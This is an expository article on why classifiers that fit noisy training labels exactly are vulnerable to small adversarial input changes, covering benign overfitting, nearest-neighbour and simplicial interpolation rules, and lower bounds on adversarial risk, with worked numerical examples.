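# Why classifiers that fit noisy labels exactly are vulnerable to small input changes

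## Exact fitting, wrong labels and small input changes

A classifier is a function that assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. A learning algorithm builds the function from training examples, which are inputs paired with recorded labels. Some of these labels are usually wrong, even in the collections that researchers use as standard tests. In *How benign is benign overfitting?*, Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) found mislabelled images in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and in CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes.

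Many modern models reproduce all of their training labels, including the wrong ones, and still do well on new inputs. They are also known to be vulnerable to changes in a picture that are too slight for a person to see, which can turn a correct answer into an absurd one. *Fit without fear* (Belkin, 2021) gives the example of a dog that was classified as an ostrich after such a change. Researchers have proposed several causes, and Belkin thinks it plausible that more than one contributes. One proposed cause is wrong labels in the training data. A model that reproduces a wrong label gives a wrong answer at that training input, so anyone who can shift a nearby input to the same point also gets the wrong answer. The damage depends on how close ordinary inputs lie to such points and how far the error spreads around each one.

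### Two ways to count errors

Take two classes, 0 and 1, and let X be a random input with label Y. The true probability p(x) is the chance that an input x carries label 1:

p(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x)

The probability p(x) that an input x has label 1 can lie strictly between 0 and 1 because the input does not determine the label (two patients may have identical records, but only one falls ill) or because the people who recorded the labels made mistakes. The Bayes classifier, written f\*, predicts the more probable label at each input, 1 where p(x) is above 1/2 and 0 elsewhere. No classifier has a lower expected error. At an input x, f\* errs with probability p(x) or 1 − p(x), whichever is smaller.

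Label noise is the presence of training labels that differ from the correct or more probable label, and the noise rate q is the fraction of labels that differ. Most theory assumes uniform label noise, which flips every training label independently with the same probability q. The probability p(x) that an input x is labeled 1 then becomes q where the correct label is 0 and 1 − q where it is 1. If q is below one half, the correct label is still the more probable one, so the Bayes classifier does not change.

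An interpolating classifier f gives every training input its recorded label, right or wrong, so f(xᵢ) = yᵢ for all n training examples. Many methods first produce a real number, such as an estimate of p(x), and predict class 1 where that number exceeds 1/2. An interpolating estimator is an estimate that equals the recorded label at every training input. Since recorded labels are 0 or 1, it must equal 0 or 1 at each training input, even in a region where the true probability is 0.1 throughout.

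The standard risk of a classifier is its expected error on fresh, unaltered inputs:

R(f) = P( f(X) ≠ Y )

The adversarial risk allows an attacker to move each fresh input first, by at most the perturbation radius r:

R_r(f) = P( some x′ with ‖x′ − X‖ ≤ r has f(x′) ≠ Y )

The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of a change. Two common choices are straight-line distance and the largest change to any single coordinate, such as one pixel. An input x′ that makes the event happen is an adversarial example. The adversarial risk equals the standard risk when r is zero, and it is never lower than the standard risk.

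Papers measure a classifier's error against different references. Sanyal and colleagues use the label Y, as above, whereas *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (Paleka and Sanyal, 2022) uses the output of a noise-free true classifier. The choice matters when the fresh labels are noisy too. With 10% uniform noise, the Bayes classifier has an error of 10% against the noisy labels and zero against the true classifier.

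### Class, probability and truth

The formula for adversarial risk compares the prediction at the moved input with the label of the original one. This is one of three definitions in use that Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) distinguished in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*. An attack may count as a success when the prediction changes, when the new prediction differs from the true class of the original input, or when it differs from the true class of the moved input. All three agree if the classifier was right about the original input and the move was too small to change the true class. Otherwise, they can differ. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) changed 20 pixels of a handwritten 3 and obtained what people read as a 5. A classifier that still outputs "3" is now wrong, but adversarial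 risk as defined above does not count that error, and it would count a switch to the right answer as an error. The definition is therefore sensible only when r is too small for a move to change the true class.

A jump in the predicted class also differs from a steep rise in the predicted probability. With a threshold of 0.5, an estimate can climb from 0.05 to 0.45 over a tiny distance without changing the class, while a rise from 0.499 to 0.501 changes it. The steep climb would mislead a doctor who reads the number as a patient's risk, but it would not affect an automatic filter that uses only the class. The usual measure of steepness is the Lipschitz constant, the maximum rate at which a function's output can change per unit of input change. It is informative for a continuous probability estimate but useless for a classifier's 0-or-1 output, because any jump makes it infinite.

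### How exact fitting lost its bad name

Each training label imposes one condition on a model. A model with more adjustable weights than training examples can often satisfy all the conditions in many different ways. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, proved that a simple two-layer neural network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labelling of n inputs in d dimensions. They also showed that ordinary training finds such fits, by replacing every label in CIFAR-10 with a random one and training standard networks without adjusting the training settings. A network with about 1.6 million weights reached 100% accuracy on the random training labels and about 10% on the test set, the same as guessing among ten classes. On ImageNet, with a million random labels from 1,000 categories, a larger network fitted 95.20% of them. Training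 lowers a loss that measures disagreement with the recorded labels, whether or not those labels are correct.

Statisticians had long taught that an exact fit to noisy labels was worthless. Belkin, Hsu and Mitra (2018), in *Overfitting or perfect fitting?*, quote a textbook that rejects a procedure because its result "interpolates the data and hence is not a reasonable estimate". Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, explain the theory behind this view. Low training error is good evidence of low error on fresh inputs if the model comes from a class of limited capacity, meaning limited flexibility in fitting arbitrary labels. The typical bound on the gap between the two errors grows with the square root of the ratio of capacity to the number of training examples. If a class is flexible enough to fit pure noise, its capacity is so large that the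 bound guarantees nothing. The standard advice was therefore to choose a model flexible enough to fit the pattern but not the wrong labels.

The evidence against this view built up slowly. In 1995 the statistician Leo Breiman asked why neural networks with so many weights did not overfit. Belkin recounts stronger evidence from experiments on kernel machines, which predict with a weighted sum of similarities to the training inputs. The experimenters redrew up to 80% of the labels at random and fitted the result exactly. When 80% of the labels in a two-class problem are redrawn, half of those are still correct by chance, so the Bayes classifier errs on 40% of fresh noisy labels and a coin toss on 50%. The best kernel machine had zero training error and came very close to the Bayes classifier's error rate. A capacity bound that explained this would have to fall between 40% and 50%, and Belkin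 knows of no general bound that tight.

*Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (2019), by Bartlett, Long and colleagues, gave the name "benign overfitting" to fitting noisy training labels exactly while the standard risk still approaches the best achievable. In their linear setting, the directions that matter little for prediction must far outnumber the training examples, because those directions can absorb the noise. Around the same time, researchers popularised "double descent", in which error falls, rises and then falls again as a model gains weights, although *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces the pattern back some three decades further. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (2022) reports that many standard networks trained to an exact fit are instead "tempered", meaning that their error settles above the best achievable level. According to *What Interpolators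 Store and What They Express* (2026), benign and tempered models memorise the same amount of noise but differ in how much of it affects their predictions on new inputs. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) points out that almost all proofs of benign overfitting in neural networks concern inputs with many more dimensions than there are training examples. Belkin notes that in practice engineers typically stop training a network before it fits the data exactly.

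"Benign" here describes a model's average error on fresh inputs. That average can be low even if the model errs in tiny regions around the wrong labels, because a random input almost never lands in them, but an attacker can choose inputs that do. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, show that when models predict real-valued quantities, exact fitting need not slow the rate at which standard risk falls, but can do substantial damage when someone can shift the inputs.

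### One wrong label in ten, on a line

Suppose inputs are spread uniformly over the interval from 0 to 1 and the correct label is always 0. With n = 1,000 training examples and a noise rate of q = 0.1, about 100 examples are wrongly labelled 1. Suppose also that the fitted classifier outputs 1 within 0.00001 of each wrongly labelled point and 0 everywhere else. It then fits every training label, including the wrong ones. Its errors fall in about 100 intervals, each 0.00002 wide, which together cover about 0.002 of the line, so it misclassifies about 0.2% of new inputs.

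Now let an attacker move an input x by up to r. The attack can succeed if a wrongly labelled point lies within r of x, that is, in a window of width 2r. Any one training example falls in the window with probability 2r and has a wrong label with probability q, so it does both with probability 2qr. The chance that all n examples fail to do so is (1 − 2qr)ⁿ, which is very nearly exp(−2nqr). The adversarial risk is therefore about

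1 − exp(−2nqr)

if one ignores the ends of the line and the small width of the wrong stretches themselves.

| Training examples n | Radius r | Expected wrong labels within r | Inputs open to attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | 0.02 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.2 | 18% |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 2 | 86% |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 2 | 86% |

An input shifted by a random amount of up to 0.001 still lands in a wrong stretch only about 0.2% of the time, whereas a chosen shift within the same limit succeeds for 18% of inputs. Adversarial risk counts an input if a misclassified point exists within r, even if that point would be hard to find. Finding it is easy here because at r = 0.001 a wrong stretch fills 1% of the window, so about a hundred random tries will usually find it.

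The last row of the table shows that more data makes the classifier more vulnerable. The formula depends only on the product of n, q and r, so if the training set grows tenfold at the same noise rate, an attacker can do the same damage by moving inputs a tenth as far. Cleaning the labels until only 1% are wrong would only cancel out the tenfold growth. The standard risk can fall even as the adversarial risk rises. If the wrong stretches shrink a hundredfold while n grows tenfold, the share of misclassified inputs drops from 0.2% to 0.02%, but the share open to attack at r = 0.001 rises from 18% to 86%. Sanyal and colleagues describe the extreme case, a classifier that is wrong only at the mislabelled training points. Those points have no width, so the standard risk is zero, but the formula for the adversarial risk is unchanged. Belkin, Hsu and Mitra proved a general version, in which the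 misclassified inputs become vanishingly rare but still occur arbitrarily close to every input.

If the classes in the same example come from a continuous predicted probability, that probability has to climb from 1/2 to 1 within 0.00001 of each wrong label, an average slope of 50,000. A gentler function could join each wrong label to its neighbours by straight lines. Training points lie about 0.001 apart on average, so typical slopes would be nearer 1,000. But this function would cross 1/2 halfway to each neighbour, so it would misclassify about 10% of fresh inputs even without an attack. On this line, a function that fits the noise exactly can have low standard risk only if it is very steep.

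The mechanism described so far applies to one dimension, where even a narrow window soon contains a wrong label. In many dimensions, points can lie so far apart that most inputs have no wrong label within reach of a small change. The effect also depends on the shape of the fitted function, which may spread each error much further than 0.00001 or in directions that an attacker can easily use.

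## Nearest-neighbour and triangulation rules that fit every label

The 1-nearest-neighbour rule, the simplest interpolating classifier, gives each input the label of the closest training example. A training input is its own closest example, so the rule reproduces every recorded label, right or wrong, without any fitting procedure. Belkin and colleagues start from this rule and analyse two others that fit the same labels but limit the effect of each wrong label to a smaller region. All three predict from nearby examples alone, which makes it possible to work out how often and where they err.

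In a large training set, the closest example to a fresh input x is so near that both have almost the same true probability p(x). Their labels behave like two independent tosses of the same biased coin, which disagree with probability 2p(x)(1 − p(x)). Averaged over all inputs, this probability is the nearest-neighbour rule's limiting standard risk, which is at most twice that of the Bayes classifier. With clear classes and 10% uniform label noise, the limit is 18%, compared with 10% for the Bayes classifier. Measured against the correct labels, the rule errs on 10% of inputs, because one input in ten has a mislabelled closest example.

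An attacker can do far more damage than that, because a larger training set puts wrong labels closer to any given input, as in the example on the line. *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2017) proves that the distance from x to the nearest change of class shrinks to zero as the training set grows, wherever p(x) lies strictly between 0 and 1, assuming that the inputs have a probability density and that p is continuous around x.

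### Straight lines inside a simplex

In two dimensions, one can join the training inputs into a mesh of triangles. In three dimensions the pieces are tetrahedra, and in d dimensions they are simplices, bodies with d + 1 corners. Simplicial interpolation keeps the recorded label at each corner and lets the estimate change at a constant rate in between. Any input x inside a simplex is a weighted average of the corners, with weights wᵢ that are never negative and add up to 1. The estimate applies the same weights to the labels:

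p̂(x) = Σ wᵢ yᵢ

At a corner, that corner has weight 1 and the others have weight 0, so the estimate equals the recorded label.

Suppose the correct label is 0 throughout a simplex, but one corner is wrongly labelled 1. The estimate at x is then the weight of that corner. It exceeds 1/2, the threshold for predicting class 1, only in a smaller copy of the simplex at that corner. The copy's edges are half as long, so in d dimensions it has 1/2^d of the volume. The nearest-neighbour rule misclassifies about 1/d of the simplex, or exactly 1/(d + 1) if all the edges are equally long. The table compares the two rules for that equal-edged case. Its last column gives the distance from the centre of the simplex to the region that simplicial interpolation misclassifies.

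| Dimensions d | Share wrong, nearest neighbour | Share wrong, simplicial | Distance from centre, in edge lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 25% | 0.14 |
| 10 | 9% | 0.1% | 0.30 |
| 20 | 5% | 0.0001% | 0.33 |

In 20 dimensions, a random input in the simplex has about one chance in a million of landing in the misclassified region. Yet that region is only about a third of an edge length from the centre, and the distance never exceeds 0.36 edge lengths in any number of dimensions. From anywhere in the simplex, moving halfway to the mislabelled corner is enough to change the class. Extra dimensions therefore make errors on random inputs much rarer, but offer far less protection against someone who knows which direction to move the input.

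The low volume also keeps the standard risk low. Belkin and colleagues assume that p is smooth and that inputs are spread uniformly over a convex region. For fixed d, as the number of examples grows, the expected squared distance between p̂ and p settles at no more than 2/(d + 2) times the average variance of the labels. At a random point in a simplex, the squares of the d + 1 weights add up to 2/(d + 2) on average, so averaging the labels multiplies the variance of their noise by that factor. If p(x) also stays at least a fixed distance from 1/2, the classifier's error exceeds the Bayes error by a proportion that falls exponentially with d. Without that condition, the bound on the gap falls only as 1/√d.

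For any fixed dimension d, however, some excess error may remain no matter how much data there is. In one dimension, simplicial interpolation joins neighbouring labels with straight lines, which gives the same classes as the nearest-neighbour rule. The results for high dimensions also hold only in the limit of small simplices, and filling a high-dimensional space with small simplices takes an enormous number of examples.

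### Infinite weight at the data points

The third rule removes the remaining error by averaging over more examples as data accumulates. It takes the k nearest examples to x and measures their distances in units of the distance to the next one out:

tᵢ = ‖x − xᵢ‖ / ‖x − x₍ₖ₊₁₎‖

Each tᵢ therefore lies between 0 and 1. The estimate is a weighted average of the k labels, with weights that grow without limit as the distance falls to zero:

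p̂(x) = Σ tᵢ^(−a) yᵢ / Σ tᵢ^(−a), with 0 < a < d/2

The infinite weight forces an exact fit. Multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by t₁^a makes the first example contribute y₁ to the top and 1 to the bottom. Every other term then has a factor of t₁^a, which goes to zero as x approaches the training input x₁, so only y₁ remains. The estimate therefore moves continuously towards the recorded label, even if all the surrounding examples have a different one.

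Take d = 3, a = 1 and ten neighbours, and let the correct label be 0. One neighbour carries a wrong 1 and sits at scaled distance s. The other nine carry the correct 0, and for simplicity their distance stays at 0.9 as x moves. The predicted probability is

p̂ = (1/s) / (1/s + 9/0.9) = 1 / (1 + 10s)

| Scaled distance s to the wrong label | Predicted probability of class 1 |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 |
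| 0.5 | 0.17 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.91 |

At a distance of 0.9, the wrong label has the same weight as each of the others, and the estimate is the plain average of one in ten. At 0.5, the estimate is only 0.07 higher. The class changes at 0.1, and most of the remaining rise to 1 happens within a ball of that radius, which fills 0.1³ of the neighbourhood's volume, or about 0.1%. With 100 neighbours and still one wrong label, the class would change at about 0.009, and the ball would fill less than a millionth of the volume.

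The exponent a must stay below d/2 so that rare close neighbours don't make the average too noisy. The noise in p̂ depends on the squares of the weights. For examples spread evenly through a ball, the average squared weight is d/(d − 2a), which is 3 in the worked example and becomes infinite when a reaches d/2. Belkin and colleagues proved an error bound that contains this factor divided by k, so a larger k reduces the noise, but it also brings in more distant examples, where p may differ. If p has a finite Lipschitz constant, k should grow as n^(2/(2 + d)), and the expected squared error then falls as n^(−2/(2 + d)). No method can guarantee a faster rate for such functions, whether or not it fits the labels exactly, but this rate is guaranteed only for unaltered inputs.

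The exponent a also determines the shape of each peak. With a = 1, the peak at a wrong label is a cone with a slope of 10 per neighbourhood radius, so it gets steeper as the neighbourhood shrinks. With a below 1, the peak is a spike with infinite slope at the tip. In one dimension a must be below 1/2, so every isolated wrong label produces such a spike, and the estimate is continuous but has no finite Lipschitz constant.

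### Misclassified points near every input

Belkin and colleagues generalised this picture of many tiny peaks in a theorem about interpolating classifiers. Let Aₙ be the set of inputs where a classifier trained on n examples disagrees with the Bayes classifier. The theorem assumes that the inputs fill a bounded, closed region with non-zero density and that p(x) is strictly between 0 and 1 throughout it. The classifier must also interpolate and be consistent, meaning that its standard risk approaches the Bayes risk as n grows. Consistency makes the probability of Aₙ shrink to zero. Yet for any distance ε > 0 and any confidence level below 100%, if the training set is large enough, every input in the region is within 2ε of Aₙ with at least that confidence.

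The proof covers the region with a finite number of balls of radius ε. Each training example has some chance of landing in a given ball with a label that differs from the Bayes prediction. Since the number of balls is finite, every ball will almost surely contain at least one such example once there are enough examples. An interpolating classifier reproduces that example's label, so its input belongs to Aₙ. Every x in the region shares a ball with one of these inputs, so it is at most 2ε from a point in Aₙ.

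On the unit interval, the argument needs relatively few examples. If the interval is divided into 100 pieces of width 0.01 and 10% of labels are wrong, each example has a 0.001 chance of landing in a given piece with a wrong label. The chance that none of 10,000 examples does so is 0.999^10,000, or about 0.00005, so the chance that any of the 100 pieces lacks a wrong label is below 0.5%. In ten dimensions the same argument needs far more data. Dividing each side of a ten-dimensional cube into ten parts makes ten billion cells, and even an average of one wrong label per cell requires 100 billion examples. The theorem guarantees only that some sufficient n exists and gives no rate. Bounds for finite training sets need further assumptions about how the inputs are distributed.

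The assumption of noise everywhere is just as important. Uniform label noise satisfies it, but human mistakes may not if people mislabel only ambiguous pictures near a class boundary. Where p(x) is exactly 0 or 1 throughout a neighbourhood, the proof does not show that any label there is wrong, so the classifier could be right throughout that neighbourhood. In the talk *Predictive models from interpolation*, Hsu (2019) stated the result under the slightly stricter condition that p stays a fixed distance away from both 0 and 1.

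The covering argument doesn't require consistency, so it also works for the nearest-neighbour rule. Consistency guarantees that misclassified points are rare, even though one lies near every input. This matches what experimenters see in neural networks, where random disturbances seldom change the answer but a directed search readily finds one that does. Belkin and colleagues offer this as a possible mechanism for adversarial examples. The proof shows only that a misclassified point exists near each input, not how large the misclassified region around it is. An attacker who can set inputs only to limited precision needs a region of some width, which the peaks provide for the weighted rule.

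The same argument applies to probability estimates that interpolate the labels. They can approach p on average, but when labels are noisy everywhere, their largest error cannot shrink to zero because they must equal 0 or 1 at every training input.

### The Hilbert kernel

An older interpolating estimate has no k to choose, nor any other setting. Devroye, Györfi and Krzyzak (1998), in *The Hilbert Kernel Regression Estimate*, averaged all n labels, giving each example the weight 1/‖x − xᵢ‖^d. They proved that, for any bounded labels and any inputs with a density, the estimates converge to the true values in a weak sense, meaning that a big error is unlikely when n is large. They also proved that the estimates do not converge in the strong sense, which would require them to eventually settle down as data accumulates. As Belkin and colleagues recount it, the estimate almost surely fails to converge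 at any fixed point, even when the true function is constant and the only complication is label noise. Any given input will be misclassified infinitely many times as n grows.

In d dimensions, the number of examples between distance t and distance 2t from an input x grows in proportion to t^d, while each has a weight of roughly t^(−d). Every doubling of distance therefore adds about the same total weight, and a few very close examples can together weigh as much as the many further away. *AI without networks* (Mitra and Sire, 2021) gives formulas for the averages of powers of these weights. They imply that, at a given input, a single example holds more than half of the total weight with probability of about 1/ln n, where n is the number of examples. That is 14% for a thousand examples and 7% for a million. If that example is mislabelled, its wrong label determines the predicted class.

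If x is fixed and examples are added one at a time, the nth example gets more than half of the weight with probability of about 1/(n ln n). These probabilities shrink, but their sum has no limit. As the number of examples grows from a thousand to a million, this is expected to happen about 0.7 times, and from a million to a trillion, another 0.7 times. With 10% label noise, one in ten of these dominant examples has a wrong label and makes the prediction at x wrong. The intervals between errors grow enormously, but the errors never stop. Belkin and colleagues expect their own rules to behave similarly, though they did not prove it.

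Mitra and Sire also found that, for large n, the expected squared error at x is the label variance divided by ln n, whatever the number of dimensions. Halving the error therefore requires squaring the size of the training set. The weighted k-neighbour rule improves much faster in low dimensions because it ignores distant examples.

Barzilai, Kornowski and Shamir (2025), in *Overfitting Regimes of Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators*, studied exponents other than d, with all n examples still taking part. Nadaraya-Watson estimates average labels using distance-based weights. Overfitting is benign only when the exponent is exactly d. With a larger exponent, the closest examples dominate, and the rule behaves like a vote among a fixed number of neighbours. Its error against the correct labels then stays above zero but is at most proportional to the noise rate, up to a logarithmic factor. The misclassified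 regions are large but surround only the wrong labels. With a smaller exponent, distant examples dominate. For some arrangements of the classes, the error then stays above a fixed level even if the noise is negligible. Barzilai et al. call this catastrophic overfitting.

They illustrated the asymmetry with 2,000 examples on a line, 10% from a small class at one end and 90% from a large class at the other. For exponents below 1, the error quickly reached 10% at every noise rate, because the large class outvoted the small one even in the small class's region. For exponents above 1, the error rose gradually with the noise rate. In a second simulation, the inputs lay on the surface of a sphere in three-dimensional space, and the best exponent was 2, the dimension of the surface. When the true dimension of the data is unknown, they suggest erring towards an exponent that is too large rather than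 too small.

An exponent below d is catastrophic here, but Belkin and colleagues require one below d/2. The difference arises because their rule gives no weight to examples beyond the kth neighbour, so the influence of distant examples cannot accumulate. Barzilai and colleagues measured errors on random test inputs and did not simulate an attacker. The rules fit the wrong labels exactly with any of these exponents, so the covering argument applies to each of them if there is noise everywhere. The exponent changes how much of the surrounding space is also misclassified.

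### Neighbour rules that ignore some labels

Belkin and colleagues suspect that vulnerability may be a general weakness of interpolating methods, and they cite the analysis by Wang and colleagues of local rules that do not interpolate. That analysis only partly supports their suspicion. The theorem that the distance to a change of class shrinks also applies to a vote among any fixed number of neighbours. Such a vote overrules many of the wrong training labels, so it ought to help if exact fitting causes the vulnerability.

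With 10% label noise, a majority vote among five neighbours is wrong at about 0.9% of inputs. But an attacker can search for an input where the vote fails, and a larger training set puts more separate groups of five within reach. With 1,000 groups, the chance that every one votes correctly is about 0.02%. A classifier can therefore be vulnerable in this way without fitting every label exactly, if its predictions depend on so few labels that most of them are wrong somewhere nearby.

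A k-nearest-neighbour vote becomes robust when k grows quickly enough with the training set. Wang and colleagues proved that if k is at least of the order of √(d n log n), for n examples in d dimensions, the regions where the vote withstands an attack approach those of the Bayes classifier. With that many neighbours, the average label is close to its expected value around every possible location at once, so an attacker cannot find one where chance has skewed the vote. Ordinary accuracy requires only that k grow without limit, however slowly. For a million examples in ten dimensions, the formula gives about 12,000 neighbours, to be multiplied by an unspecified constant. Wang and colleagues consider this too many for practical use and leave open whether robustness requires it.

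They proposed cleaning the training set instead. Their procedure first keeps every example whose label agrees with a clear majority of the surrounding labels and whose neighbours within distance r have the same clear majority. It then keeps as many of the other examples as it can without leaving two with opposite labels within r of each other. The 1-nearest-neighbour rule runs on the remaining examples. It still fits every label it receives, but the cleaning has removed most isolated wrong labels. In tests on three datasets against several attacks, this version did better than, or about as well as, the ordinary rule and a version with adversarial training.

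Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2020), in *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?*, considered two classes that lie more than 2r apart, with every label correct. As the data grows, the 1-nearest-neighbour rule becomes fully robust to moves of almost r, even though it fits every label. This is because a point that starts in one class and moves by less than r is still closer to that class than to the other, and no training point has a wrong label.

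Some rules are still vulnerable on such data. A histogram classifier divides the space into cells, takes a majority vote in each, and gives empty cells a default label. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri put one class between 0 and 0.25 and the other between 0.5 and 1, with the second class as the default, so the empty gap between them gets the second class's label. With r = 0.1, an attacker can change the predicted class of any input from the first class that lies above 0.15 by pushing it into the gap. If the classes are equally common, 20% of inputs are open to attack, although ordinary accuracy is perfect and no label is wrong. Kernel classifiers, which weight examples by distance, are safe on separated classes if their weights fall faster than any inverse power of distance. The Hilbert kernel is itself an inverse power, so this guarantee does not cover it.

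For classes that overlap, Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri analysed adversarial pruning, an earlier method that deletes as few training examples as possible until opposite labels are more than 2r apart. They proved that the nearest-neighbour rule, trained on the remaining examples, approaches the lowest adversarial risk that any classifier can achieve. The Bayes classifier may have a much higher adversarial risk. If the more probable label alternates over distances shorter than r, an attacker can always make the Bayes classifier give the wrong answer, while a classifier that gives the same answer everywhere is right half the time and the attacker cannot change its answer.

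The theory was tested on two interlocking half-moon shapes. When the moons were cleanly separated, the share of inputs classified correctly despite an attack approached 100% for the nearest-neighbour rule and 50% for the histogram as the training set grew. The positions of the points were then blurred until the moons overlapped, and the data were pruned for both methods. The shares approached 80% for the nearest-neighbour rule and 70% for the histogram. Neither method was run on the blurred data without pruning, so the experiment does not show how much of the 80% was due to pruning.

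## What holds for every classifier that fits noisy labels

The covering argument in the last section works for any interpolating classifier, but it doesn't specify how many examples are enough. Two later theorems give a sufficient number. Both assume uniform label noise at rate q in the training set and count errors on fresh inputs against the correct labels.

### Dense balls of a single class

Sanyal and colleagues proved the earlier theorem, for inputs that crowd into a limited number of places. A ball is the set of all points within a given distance of a centre. Take N balls of radius r/2, where r is the attacker's perturbation radius. Together they must hold at least a share c₁ of all inputs, and each must hold at least c₂/N, for some c₂ no larger than c₁. Each ball must also contain inputs of only one correct class. If the number of training examples satisfies

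n ≥ (N / (q c₂)) · ln(N/δ)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every interpolating classifier has an adversarial risk of at least c₁.

The proof bounds the chance that some ball in the cover contains no mislabelled example. Each training example has a chance of at least qc₂/N of landing in a given ball with a wrong label. The chance that none of the n examples does is at most exp(−nqc₂/N), which the condition on n makes no larger than δ/N. Over all N balls these chances sum to at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ every ball contains a mislabelled example. An attacker can therefore move any new input in a ball a distance of at most r to reach a mislabelled example, where the classifier gives the wrong answer.

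That last step can fail if a ball contains two classes. Suppose the only mislabelled example in a ball is a dog picture labelled "cat". If an attacker moves a cat picture onto that example, the classifier outputs "cat", which is correct for the original picture.

Paleka and Sanyal doubt that dense single-class balls exist in real image collections. They found that distances between CIFAR-10 images of different classes are not much larger than distances within a class, so a ball large enough to hold many cats would probably hold dogs as well. Smaller balls avoid this mixing but are almost empty. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distance from each CIFAR-10 training image to the closest one with a different label. The smallest distance was 0.212 in the maximum norm, which measures the largest change to any single pixel value on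 a scale from 0 to 1. Experimenters usually allow attacks of up to 0.031. A ball of that radius around a training image contains no image of another class and probably no other image of the same class, so it would take an enormous number of balls to hold a sizeable share of all possible images.

Sanyal and colleagues also constructed a task that isolates the effect of exact fitting. The inputs lie within 1/4 of certain whole numbers, and the class depends on whether a hidden subset of the nearest whole number's binary digits contains an odd number of ones. A classifier restricted to rules of this type cannot match randomly flipped labels. With enough examples, the rule with the fewest training errors classifies every new input correctly, even when the input is shifted by almost 1/4. A more flexible classifier, which can output 1 on any collection of intervals, can fit every flipped label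 and still have a standard risk of zero. But every classifier of this type that fits the labels exactly has an adversarial risk of at least 10%.

### Dropping the single-class assumption

Paleka and Sanyal removed the assumptions about dense balls and single classes. Let C be any closed, bounded region that contains a share μ(C) of all inputs. Its covering number N is the smallest number of balls of radius r/2 that together cover it. If

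n ≥ (8N / (μ(C) q)) · ln(2N/δ)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every interpolating classifier has an adversarial risk of at least μ(C)/4. When all inputs lie in a bounded region, C can be the whole region, and the guaranteed risk is 25%.

With two classes, one of them must account for at least half of the inputs in C. The proof uses only inputs of that class, called class 0 here. On average, at least μ(C)n/2 training examples belong to class 0 and lie in C, and a standard bound on random counts shows that the actual number is very unlikely to be less than μ(C)n/4. An interpolating classifier outputs 1 at a mislabelled class 0 example, which is wrong for any class 0 input that an attacker moves there. The ball may also contain class 1 inputs, but the proof leaves them out.

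Some of the N balls may hold so few inputs that no training example lands in them, so the proof discards each ball that holds less than 1/(2N) of the class 0 inputs in C. At most N balls are discarded, so together they hold less than half of those inputs, and the remaining balls hold at least half. Each class 0 training example in C has a chance of at least q/(2N) of landing in a given remaining ball with a wrong label. With μ(C)n/4 such examples, the chance that none does is at most exp(−μ(C)nq/(8N)), which is at most δ/(2N) under the condition on n. The chance that any remaining ball lacks a wrong label is therefore at most δ/2. The other δ/2 covers the chance that there are fewer than μ(C)n/4 such examples.

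Every class 0 input in a remaining ball is now within r of a mislabeled training point. These inputs make up at least half of class 0's share of C, and that share is at least half of μ(C), so they account for at least a quarter of μ(C).

If the data fall into dense single-class balls, C can be the union of those balls. The required number of examples then grows as N/(qc₁) instead of N/(qc₂), which is an improvement when some balls are much sparser than others, but the guaranteed risk drops from c₁ to c₁/4.

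### The bound on a line

For the interval from 0 to 1 in the first section, suppose the noise rate is 0.1 and the perturbation radius is 0.01. Balls of radius 0.005 are intervals of width 0.01, so N = 100. For a failure probability of δ = 0.05, the general theorem requires 8 × 100/0.1 × ln(4,000), or about 66,000 examples. The single-class theorem also applies here, with c₁ = c₂ = 1.

| Method | Training examples | Inputs open to attack |
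|---|---|---|
| Direct calculation | 1,000 | 86% on average |
| Single-class theorem | 7,600 | 100%, with 95% confidence |
| General theorem | 66,000 | at least 25%, with 95% confidence |

By direct calculation, 144 examples are enough to expose 25% of inputs on average. With 1,000 examples, each interval contains one wrong label on average, but the general theorem requires 66 times as many examples. The logarithm contributes a factor of about 8.3, which makes it very likely that every interval contains a wrong label. The remaining factor of 8 allows for a second class, a shortage of examples and balls of unequal density. This line has only one class and the same density everywhere, so most of that factor is unnecessary here.

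### Why many dimensions change the picture

In the maximum norm, the points within r of an input form a cube with sides of length 2r. Suppose 100 wrongly labeled points are scattered uniformly over a unit cube in d dimensions and r is 0.1. Ignoring the edges, an attacker can reach 0.2^d of the unit cube from any input.

| Dimensions d | Share of the cube within reach | Expected wrong labels within reach |
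|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20 |
| 2 | 4% | 4 |
| 3 | 0.8% | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.03% | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 0.00001 |

In ten dimensions, the chance that any of the 100 wrong labels is within reach is about 1 in 100,000.

An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so it is a point in 784 dimensions. Paleka and Sanyal estimated that their theorem would require about 10^784 examples to guarantee anything at r = 0.2. This estimate is higher than necessary, because cubes with sides of 0.2 are small enough, and 5^784 of them, or about 10^548, fill the space. Both figures are far larger than the 50,000 images used in the experiments that the theorem was meant to explain.

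Real images fill only part of the cube. If they lie on a surface with only k dimensions, the covering number depends mainly on k, and a much smaller training set might be enough. Paleka and Sanyal tested this explanation on a neural network trained on CIFAR-10. For a fixed training set, the theorem implies that increasing the radius r can offset a reduction in the noise rate q if q·r^k stays the same. The network's adversarial error was about 80% with 70% noise and a radius of 0.001, and also with 10% noise and a radius of 0.004. A fourfold increase in radius therefore offset a sevenfold reduction in noise, which gives 4^k = 7 and a k of about 1.4, an implausibly low number of dimensions for photographs of animals and vehicles.

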